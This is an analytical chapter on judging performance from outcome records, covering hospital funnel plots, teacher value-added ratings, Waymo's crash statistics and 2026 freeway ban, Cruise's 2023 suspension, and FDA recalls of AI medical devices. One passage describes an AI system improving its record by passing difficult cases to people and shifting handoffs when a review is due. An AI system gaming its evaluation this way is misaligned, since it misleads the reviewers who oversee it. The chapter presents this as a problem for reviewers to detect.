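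The British statistician David Spiegelhalter has promoted the funnel plot as a better display. Each hospital is a dot, with its death rate on the vertical axis and the amount of evidence, such as the number of operations, on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the benchmark, and a curve above it and another below mark the range that chance alone would usually produce. The curves get closer together as the evidence grows. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) uses one pair of curves that should contain 95% of hospitals if all are performing to the benchmark, and a wider pair that should contain 99.8%.

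*Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* gives a benchmark death rate of 2.7% for removing the head of the pancreas. On a funnel plot, a hospital with 40 operations exceeds the upper limit only if its death rate passes about 14%, or six deaths compared with about one at the benchmark rate. With 200 operations, the limit is about 7%, or 14 deaths compared with about five at the benchmark rate. A hospital with four deaths in 40 operations (10%) is within its limit, while one with 16 deaths in 200 (8%) is above it. The first hospital may well be worse, but there is less evidence against it because it did fewer operations.

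A single surgeon's results provide even less evidence. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* calculates that a surgeon who performs 50 pancreatic operations a year would need a death rate more than five times the average to fall outside a similarly strict limit.

A dot outside the funnel may also be there by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the yearly change in MRSA, a drug-resistant blood infection, at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen fell outside the 95% limits, where about eight would have fallen by chance alone. HealthGrades, an American rating service, used narrower limits that 10% of hospitals would fall outside even if all were identical, and it gave its worst or best rating to between 20% and 30% of hospitals. Spiegelhalter and colleagues concluded that between a third and a half of those ratings were false.

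Stricter limits are better at separating real differences from chance. *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots from 2009–2018* covers 176 French hospitals. In the first six years, seven fell outside the 99.8% limits, when chance would have produced fewer than one. Three of the seven stood out again in the next four years, which is more than chance would explain, but the other four did not.

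Very large hospitals have such narrow limits that many fall outside them because of trivial differences, or because of differences between patients that the analysts failed to record. Spiegelhalter and colleagues widen the limits to allow for how much ordinary hospitals differ beyond chance, but there is more than one way to do this, and the choice can change which hospitals fall outside. In the third quarter of 2006, Mid Staffordshire, the trust later at the centre of a public inquiry into poor care, fell outside the strict limits for emergency deaths under one method and inside them under another.

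### Comparing like with like

A hospital that treats sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is equally good. Analysts correct for this with case-mix adjustment. They group patients by age, diagnosis and other recorded facts, take each group's chance of death from a large set of records, and calculate how many deaths the hospital would have if it did as well as average. Significance's *Stafford Hospital* gives an example from the English index. If a trust admits 100 otherwise healthy men over 90 with a stroke, and men in that group have a 30% chance of dying, the analysts expect 30 deaths. They then divide the hospital's actual deaths by its expected deaths.

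Adjusting hospital death rates for how ill patients were can only use information that was recorded. *The impact of disease severity adjustment on hospital standardised mortality ratios* tested how much this matters for stroke deaths in 78 hospitals. One calculation took account of patients' other illnesses, and a fuller one also took account of how severe the stroke was. The simpler calculation found ten of the 12 hospitals that the fuller one picked out, and wrongly added one more. At stricter limits it found only seven of 11. Hospitals commonly moved several places in the ranking between the two calculations, and some moved as many as 14.

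A simple adjustment for schools is to compare pupils' scores with their own from a year earlier. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, describe how some states rated schools on the average gain between one grade and the next. This is fairer to schools with disadvantaged pupils, but the gains are noisier than the scores.

Researchers disagree about whether pupils' test-score gains isolate the teacher's contribution. A report by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, describes a study in which pupils' fifth-grade teachers "predicted" their *fourth*-grade scores. Those teachers could not have caused the earlier scores, so the method must have been picking up differences in which pupils each teacher got. But *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) cites an experiment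 in Los Angeles that randomly assigned pairs of teachers to classrooms. On average, the teachers' earlier ratings accurately predicted the gap between their new classes' results. I consider the experiment stronger evidence for that district, as most economists of education probably would, because random assignment removes the sorting of pupils between teachers.

 The backwards test still shows that a district that doesn't randomise should check for sorting before it trusts its ratings.

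### Shrinking noisy estimates

Adjustment for case mix does nothing about luck. For that, statisticians pull each result towards the average, by more when the result is less reliable:

best estimate = average + reliability × (observed result − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured results that comes from lasting differences. For one year of a teacher's results, Staiger and Rockoff put it between 30% and 50%. If reliability is 40% and a teacher's class gains 0.25 more than average on the test scale, the best estimate of the teacher's lasting effect is 40% of that, or 0.10. Bayes' rule made a similar adjustment in the invented example, reducing a record of three harms to an estimate of 2.2.

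Without shrinkage, a reviewer can punish someone for earlier good luck. The English government based each hospital trust's target for cutting MRSA on a single baseline year. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, and the 23 became its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target in three years out of four. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend using an average of several years as the baseline or, if that isn't possible, a shrunken baseline.

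Shrinkage makes a dangerous small hospital look close to average. The result also depends on which average the analyst chooses. Pulling the hospitals with no pancreatic deaths towards the average for all hospitals would have made them look better than they were. The average for hospitals of similar size would probably have been closer to their true death rates.

### Would a running test have caught Harold Shipman?

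Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, murdered at least 215 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a sequential test to the deaths among his older patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a version of the method could have raised the alarm at the end of 1985. By then he had killed about 64 people, and he went on to kill at least 150 more.

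Nobody could have run the test at the time, because nobody compiled death rates for individual GPs. A team at Imperial College London later found usable records from 1993 onwards and tried the method on 1,009 GPs, allowing for unrecorded differences between patients and for the number of doctors under review. Twelve GPs, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold by 1999. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

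So 11 alarms in 12 were probably false, even though the group included a murderer. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have flagged about 320. Removing every flagged doctor would be unreasonable, but checking a dozen doctors' records to find one Shipman would be well worth the trouble. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend the method as a screening tool for deciding where to investigate first.

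England's hospital regulator tested that use of outcome data directly. It chose some trusts for inspection because their figures looked suspicious and others at random. Inspectors checked the trusts' claims to have met its standards, and rejected 26% of those they checked at the suspicious trusts and 13% at the random ones. Choosing trusts by their figures doubled the rejection rate, but most of the claims checked at suspicious trusts still held up, and the random visits found problems that the figures had missed.

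### Why a harsh rule can be best for teachers

Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, estimated how often teachers are misjudged when they are evaluated by test-score gains. According to the summary of the later journal version, *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, comparing a teacher with the average gives the wrong result about 35% of the time with one year of data and 25% with three.

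Staiger and Rockoff find in a simulation that a school should dismiss about 80% of its new teachers after their first year, even though one year's results have a reliability of just 40%. The simulation assumes that the school can't tell good applicants from bad ones, that a new teacher lags an experienced one by 0.07 on the test scale in the first year and 0.02 in the second, and that about 5% of tenured teachers leave each year. With this policy, the average teacher would be better than about 70% of tenured teachers under the old system.

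Many of the dismissals would be mistakes. If lasting quality and luck both follow bell curves, about two-thirds of the above-average newcomers would lose their jobs, and two in five of the people dismissed would be above average. But about six in seven of those who stayed would also be above average, and those who stayed would teach for ten years or more. Wrongly dismissing a good teacher gives pupils another novice for a year or two, which does less harm than keeping a weak teacher who may stay for decades.

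The result survives large changes in the assumptions:

| Change | Best share to dismiss after one year |
|---|---|
| None | about 80% |
| New teachers lag twice as far behind | over 75% |
| Twice as many tenured teachers leave each year | over 70% |
| Reliability is 20% | over 70% |
| The school discounts future gains by about 15% a year | 50% |

If the school can wait until the fourth year to decide doubtful cases, the gain rises from 0.08 to 0.10, though the school should still dismiss two-thirds of newcomers after one year. A rule against dismissing anyone before four years cuts the gain to 0.06, because weak teachers stay longer.

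No district has tried this, and the weakest assumption is probably that equally good applicants will never run out. Staiger and Rockoff have some evidence for it from Los Angeles, which nearly tripled its hiring of elementary teachers in 1997 and found recruits no worse than earlier ones. But those recruits did not face an 80% chance of dismissal. Staiger and Rockoff expect that teachers would demand higher pay for the risk, and calculate that even doubling salaries would be worth it. They also warn that dismissed teachers might apply to other schools, making the pool of applicants worse.

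### What people did once the results counted

Some evidence on publishing results or setting targets is encouraging. England set a target in 2004 to halve MRSA infections by 2008 and met it. In Norway, hospitals began improvement projects after the authorities started publishing survival figures in 2011, and some raised their survival rates, according to *30-Day Survival Probabilities as a Quality Indicator for Norwegian Hospitals*. Neither case had a comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

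A randomised experiment provides more convincing evidence. In *Information and employee evaluation*, Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues (2012) gave some school principals, but not others, estimates of their teachers' performance. Principals gave more weight to the more precise estimates, as a reviewer using Bayes' rule would. Teachers with low estimates became more likely to leave, and pupils' scores rose slightly.

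People also found ways to improve the figures without doing better work. A brief from the Californian research centre PACE (2010) reports that under No Child Left Behind, the US law that judged schools by test results, schools narrowed the curriculum, taught to the test and concentrated on "bubble kids", the pupils just below the passing line.

The main worry about judging hospitals by results is that surgeons will avoid hard cases. David Dranove and colleagues reported in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery, the patients who got the operation were healthier than before, and sicker patients fared worse. Other researchers had credited New York's reports with a sharp fall in deaths after the operation. Both findings may be right, since hospitals can improve their surgery while turning some patients away.

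Imperfect risk adjustment tempts surgeons to refuse their sickest patients. Suppose an average surgeon has 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and ten with a 20% risk, but the records miss part of what makes those ten so ill, and the adjustment allows only 10% for each. The surgeon will average 3.8 deaths against an expected 2.8, and will look 36% worse than average. If the surgeon refuses the ten, the results will look average again. With accurate adjustment, they would look average either way.

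### From surgeons to AI systems

An AI developer can improve its system's record by having the system hand difficult cases to a person. This may be the safest choice for the patient, or it may only move the harm to someone else's record. A reviewer can tell the difference by counting harms among everyone who came to the system, including those it handed off, and by checking whether the share it hands off rises when a review is due. Reviewers can also adjust for how risky the cases were, as case-mix adjustment does for hospitals, but the developer often keeps the records of that risk and gains if the cases look riskier.

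Luck is a smaller problem in judging an AI system than in judging a surgeon, because a hundred hospitals can pool their records on one system and cover far more cases than one surgeon treats. But with that many cases, as with a large hospital, unrecorded differences between patients can make a good system look bad. Suppose a good system serves patients who are 20% more likely to be harmed, for a reason nobody records. If 1,000 harms are expected over 10 million uses, the system will average 1,200, far outside the limits of a funnel plot. More uses make this false verdict more certain, so a reviewer with a very long record should spend less effort on thresholds and more on finding out whose cases the system handles.

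The hundred hospitals also run copies of one system. A funnel plot would show which of them use it well, but a flaw in the system itself would raise the harm rate at every hospital. None would then fall outside the funnel unless the benchmark came from hospitals that don't use the system. Unlike a bad surgeon, who harms only their own patients, such a flaw harms patients in all hundred hospitals.

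The case for dismissing four in five teachers applies poorly to AI systems. Like Kartik and colleagues' theorem, it assumes a large supply of independent newcomers, which the AI market may not provide. It also assumes long careers, whereas a new version may replace an AI system within a year. In a rough version of Staiger and Rockoff's calculation, if teachers who passed the review stayed only one more year, the best share to dismiss would fall from 80% to a little under half.

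## Robotaxis: a long record and a sudden restriction

Robotaxis are taxis that operate with nobody behind the wheel. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Robotaxis suit outcome review better than most AI systems because the operator knows how far its cars have driven, serious crashes usually leave a police report, and human drivers on the same streets provide a benchmark. By that benchmark, Waymo has the best outcome record of any deployed AI system. In November 2026, California nevertheless barred its cars from freeways after a string of incidents in which, according to the company, no car hit anything or anyone.

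### How far a car must drive

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. To show that its rate was 20% lower, it would need about 11 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 500 years to cover the second. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before release.

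Waymo has since driven close to the first distance, mostly by carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and they now drive more than 4 million a week, about nine times as fast as RAND's hypothetical fleet.

### Expected and observed crashes

Waymo publishes and regularly updates its crash record. It takes its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires every operator of driverless cars to file. It compares them with a benchmark for human drivers, which it calculates from police crash reports in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then multiplies the human crash rate by its own mileage to estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance.

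Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer crashes. Those two figures imply about 3 observed crashes against 58 expected. The same arithmetic works for the other outcomes:

| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
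| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals treat the human rate as known and Waymo's crash count as Poisson-distributed. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. That is 1% to 15% of 58, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

The March release, Waymo (2026), covered more than 220 million miles and reported 94% fewer serious crashes (interval 82–99%), or 47 fewer. That implies 3 observed against 50 expected. The quarter added in this release therefore contributed about eight expected serious crashes and apparently none observed. I would not rely on that quarter, because Waymo marks a crash's severity "unknown" until it has the police report. But if five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 84%.

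The benchmark depends heavily on the choice of streets. Human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and 0.10 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo with the national average would be nearly meaningless in either city.

Results from a single city can also look better than the evidence supports. By March, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a driver no better than the human average would have a 30% chance of having none. The Atlanta evidence is stronger for more common outcomes, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind, where the reductions were statistically significant.

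The improvement also varies with the kind of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88, which now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo doesn't distinguish between crashes in which another driver rear-ended its car and those in which its car rear-ended another.

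Raw crash counts can mislead here, as the first section described. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

### Deaths

Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would show only that Waymo was probably no worse than average. A count that ignores fault must include a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles and one person died. One of the stopped vehicles was an empty Waymo,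 which did nothing to cause the crash.

The distance needed depends a lot on how much better the cars are. Suppose Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, in line with the reduction in its injury rate. After about 510 million miles, it would typically have one death where human drivers would have had between five and six, and the confidence interval around one death would just exclude the human rate. At its current pace, Waymo should reach that distance in the second half of 2027. RAND's estimate of billions of miles is for a car that is only 20% better than human drivers.

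Until then, the case on deaths has to rest on indirect evidence, such as serious injuries. Waymo's cars also eliminate speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which are among the most common causes of fatal crashes. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The injury evidence and the simulations are both weakest at high speed, where crashes are most likely to kill, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

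### Disputes over the comparison

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or texting, in cars of every age. A critic can fairly ask for a comparison with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A study with the insurer Swiss Re gives a partial answer. Over 25 million miles, it found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than recent models. The study accounts for the age of the car, but only indirectly for the state of the driver.

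Reporting standards also differ. Waymo has to report very minor contact, while NHTSA estimates that about 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but the national estimate may not fit San Francisco. Without the adjustment, the expected injury crashes fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those figures probably understate its advantage.

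If a Waymo stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves that crash out, because police data on human drivers would not list a car that wasn't hit either. But driverless cars might cause such crashes more often than people do, and these figures would not show it. Waymo cars also travel empty for part of the day, with nobody inside to injure, which could lower their injury count. The company replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

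Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so an outsider can also make it look worse than it is by comparing that count with the national rate of crashes. The average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, and in 2022 the national rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate would cut the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to about 32, but Waymo would still show a reduction of about 91%.

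Waymo's own researchers do most of this work. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (interval 87–99%), with no statistically significant increase in any of the 11 crash types. To address concerns about studying its own system, Waymo publishes the mileage, the identifiers of the federal crash reports and the benchmark data, so that anyone can repeat the calculations. It also quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, who considers the consistency across cities to support the conclusions. Peer review and open data help catch calculation errors but are less useful for detecting an omitted crash, so for that the public depends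 on NHTSA's power to investigate.

None of these objections comes close to reversing the result. The upper end of the interval would reach the human rate only if the serious-injury benchmark were more than six times too high. Careful drivers might plausibly have half the average rate, and compared with them the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo does concede the objection about road type. The benchmark covers only surface streets, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Waymo also has no record in heavy snow and cannot yet adjust the comparison for time of day. Its cars might be excellent on freeways, but the 95% figure is not evidence of that.

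### The closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. Most of the trouble since then has involved lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its November recall covers the later ones, and is described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update, since the company owns the cars and can send it to all of them.

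| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars drive past signs for closed ramps into work zones. Waymo limits freeway driving until it has made changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stops freeway driving. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars. |
| 16–29 June | New software goes to the fleet. Freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June. |
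| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes. |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from the state's freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars, with no remedy yet except staying off freeways. |

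The department, which licenses driverless cars in California, cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The recall dates a group of three cars to 9 November, which may be the Burlingame group or a second one. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the Waymo with their own cars, and that a video of the encounter drew more than 3.3 million views.

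The department concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into work zones where people and equipment were present. It noted that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and fixes. The order covers both driverless testing and passenger service, and has no end date. Before the order is lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

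Waymo called the Route 101 episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and said they involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, which the order did not require. Its surface-street service continued as before, at over half a million trips a week.

### What a warning event adds

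An incursion without a collision is a warning event, meaning an observed failure that caused no harm but could have. Incursions can reveal a particular situation that the software handles badly, even if Waymo's harm record shows that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

Luck also plays a different role here than with the invented systems. When one of those systems causes three harms in 10,000 uses, a reviewer has to ask whether a good design was unlucky. Bad luck can't explain why seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on one day. The software repeatedly did something it should never do at the same kind of place, and luck affected only whether a worker was standing there.

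A good average can hide a fault like this for a long time. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 44 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo, at its present rate, would have two or three. If its cars also seriously injured someone in a freeway work zone every month, the yearly total would rise to about 14, still about two-thirds below the human figure. A reviewer who looked only at the average would see no reason to act, even though road workers would face a danger that a software fix or a restriction could remove.

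Warning events also occur sooner than harms. Waymo's recall reports list 24 incidents in closed lanes or work zones over the year, compared with three serious crashes in Waymo's whole history on surface streets. But this count is weak evidence of how dangerous each incident was. If each of the 11 autumn incidents had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of no collision in any of them. This calculation assumes the incidents were independent, but at least three cars entered the same closure, so the evidence is even weaker.

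The incident counts also don't account for how much the cars drove on freeways. Waymo recorded 13 incidents in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Although the counts are similar, the rate per freeway mile may have fallen a good deal after the June fix, because Waymo limited its freeway driving during part of the first period and expanded its California service in August. Measuring the change would require the freeway mileage for both periods or, better, the number of closed lanes the cars met. There is also no human benchmark, because when people drive into closed lanes and hit nothing, usually nobody records it.

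### Acting on the warning or weighing the whole record

The department's best argument is that the record doesn't cover freeways. Even a reviewer who weighs the whole record has to ask which parts bear on the decision, and 271 million miles driven on surface streets are weak evidence of how a car behaves at 65 miles an hour beside a road crew.

The recurrence matters at least as much, because a second failure after a fix is evidence about the developer's testing as well as about the car. In June Waymo told NHTSA that its new software recognised freeway construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. The incursions then returned, and if the 9 November date is right, three happened within days of a further change. Federal investigators are also examining the software fix that was meant to stop Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses.

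Because Waymo's cars run the same software, every car that reaches the same closure may make the same mistake, as three did near Burlingame. Several cars could therefore hit pedestrians in one night, which is a reason to act before the first crash.

Restricting the cars also leads to injuries, although nobody can identify the victims. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. If the freeway restriction shifts a tenth of Waymo's miles to human drivers, and the cars' safety advantage is as large on freeways as elsewhere, there would be one extra serious-injury crash every 80 days. At the autumn pace, Waymo's cars would enter closed lanes about 22 times in that period. The restriction would therefore prevent more serious-injury crashes than it caused if more than about one in 22 of those entries led to such a crash.

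Eleven harmless entries are too few to show whether the risk is that high. If it were one in 22, a run of 11 harmless entries would have a 60% chance, and if it were one in ten, a 31% chance. The calculation also favors Waymo, because human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than in cities, which leaves less harm for Waymo to prevent there, and because some passengers will take a slower Waymo on surface streets instead. I think the restriction is justified, but by too small a margin for the department to leave it in place for years without checking.

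Those who would judge the robotaxis on their whole record can also argue that the video of the traffic break may have swayed the department. The video was frightening and widely seen, and the experiments described earlier found that people give too much weight to recent and vivid events. Eleven incidents in 40 days, over roughly three million trips, might look "isolated" to anyone who had not watched it. That concern is fair, but the order mainly cites the work zones, where incidents had been accumulating since the spring. Three million trips is also the wrong denominator, since most of those trips never went near a freeway closure.

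The case for acting depends on how narrow the action was. By Waymo's own figures, closing its entire service would allow over 40 additional serious-injury crashes a year, and warning events on freeways could not justify that. The department left service on surface streets alone, which it could do because rules it adopted in April 2026 allow targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet. The rules also bring what the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* calls "broader data reporting", which might eventually supply the missing denominators.

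The order is weaker on how the restriction would be lifted, because the department has published no failure rate that would count as good enough. A reviewer can at least learn from a warning event what to test. Waymo could stage closures on a track, send cars with human safety drivers past real ones, and simulate many more. By the rule of three, about 3,000 closures without an incursion would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. Testing this way is practicable, whereas collecting the same evidence from 3,000 real closures with no driver aboard would put road workers at risk. The staged closures would have to include difficult cases, such as a lane where another hazard pushes the car towards the cones, because Waymo named that conflict as a cause in May.

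### Cruise in 2023

California had stopped a robotaxi company once before, and more completely. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. A California State Assembly paper still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both.

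The department gave two main reasons. It considered the cars unsafe for public use, and it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging, and the officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

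One such crash would not have justified a suspension on the outcome record alone. Cruise had driven about five million miles without a driver, mostly in San Francisco. At the human crash rate that Waymo now uses for that city, average drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance. A human driver also caused the first impact. The dragging was a better reason to act because it exposed a fault in every car's software, which could pull the car over after a crash without detecting that a person was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the fault. Restricting the cars until the company had tested the correction would have dealt with it.

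A reviewer who learns that a company left out the worst part of one crash also has to doubt its other reports, including the mileage and crash counts behind any claim to be safer than human drivers. Waymo's margin is wide enough to allow for some doubt, since the reduction would still be 90% if its three serious crashes were really six. Cruise's record was too short for that, so the department had very little left to judge by once it stopped trusting the company's reports.

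Each sanction roughly matched the scope of the doubt about the company. Waymo lost access to the one setting where its incursions had raised doubts, while Cruise lost both permits after its conduct cast doubt on its whole record. Two cases can't establish that the department follows such a rule, and Cruise's crash had also badly injured a woman, which may help explain the harsher sanction. But developers will draw conclusions about what happens to companies that report failures. Much of what the public knows about the closed-lane incidents comes from recall reports that Waymo itself wrote. A company that expected to lose its whole service over such reports would have a strong reason to report fewer incidents.

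## Medical software and incident reports: the harms that are never counted

A serious car crash is hard to hide, but if medical software misses a tumour, the patient may find out a year later or never, and may not know that software read the scan. The rules described so far depend on the reviewer learning of every harm and being able to trace it to the system. In medicine both conditions often fail, sometimes in ways that favour the worse system.

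### Recalls and adverse-event reports

By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that its product resembles one already on sale but doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched these devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices.

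Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, longer than Utah's twelve-month agreement with Doctronic. They also looked for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events, to which makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and in a collection of makers' safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found none.

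Some reports may exist under names that the search missed. The reports and notices that Ren and colleagues did find seemed to be warning signs, since 27% of the devices that had one were recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest. But makers issue safety notices to announce corrective action, so some of the notices were probably part of the recall rather than early warnings.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for only 36 devices, about 5% of those it covered. Recall counts also miss problems. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that makers fixed through software updates not labeled as recalls.

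Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies probably also employ more people to look for faults and sell more copies, which gives each fault more chances to appear. The study did not adjust for how much each device was used, so it can't separate these explanations.

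### Reports that don't identify a cause

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined all 943 MAUDE reports it could link to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, about a third had no date, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional. These gaps were more common in reports on AI devices than in reports on medical devices in general.

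Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that either product is unsafe, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device. They add that the two makers may be more diligent about reporting than others.

The category on a report can also mislead. MAUDE listed two deaths among the 943 events, both in users of the glucose monitor, but the reports did not indicate that the monitor was involved in either. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst, not the software.

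Human error of this kind is common. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 reports, in which 82% of the events involved problems with getting data into the system and 11% involved the device, including its algorithm. A reviewer deciding whether to keep a system should usually count both kinds of event, because a confusing screen can injure people just as a bad model can. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since a new vendor won't help if staff would feed blurred images to any vendor's product.

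The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight reports about it in the three years or so before the maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 by November 2025. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people, and two patients who had strokes have sued.

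Reports per year rose about ninefold, but the number of operations may also have risen, and the lawsuits may have prompted more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair reading of a single report, but it doesn't explain the ninefold rise. The company could help settle the matter by publishing how many operations used the system each year.

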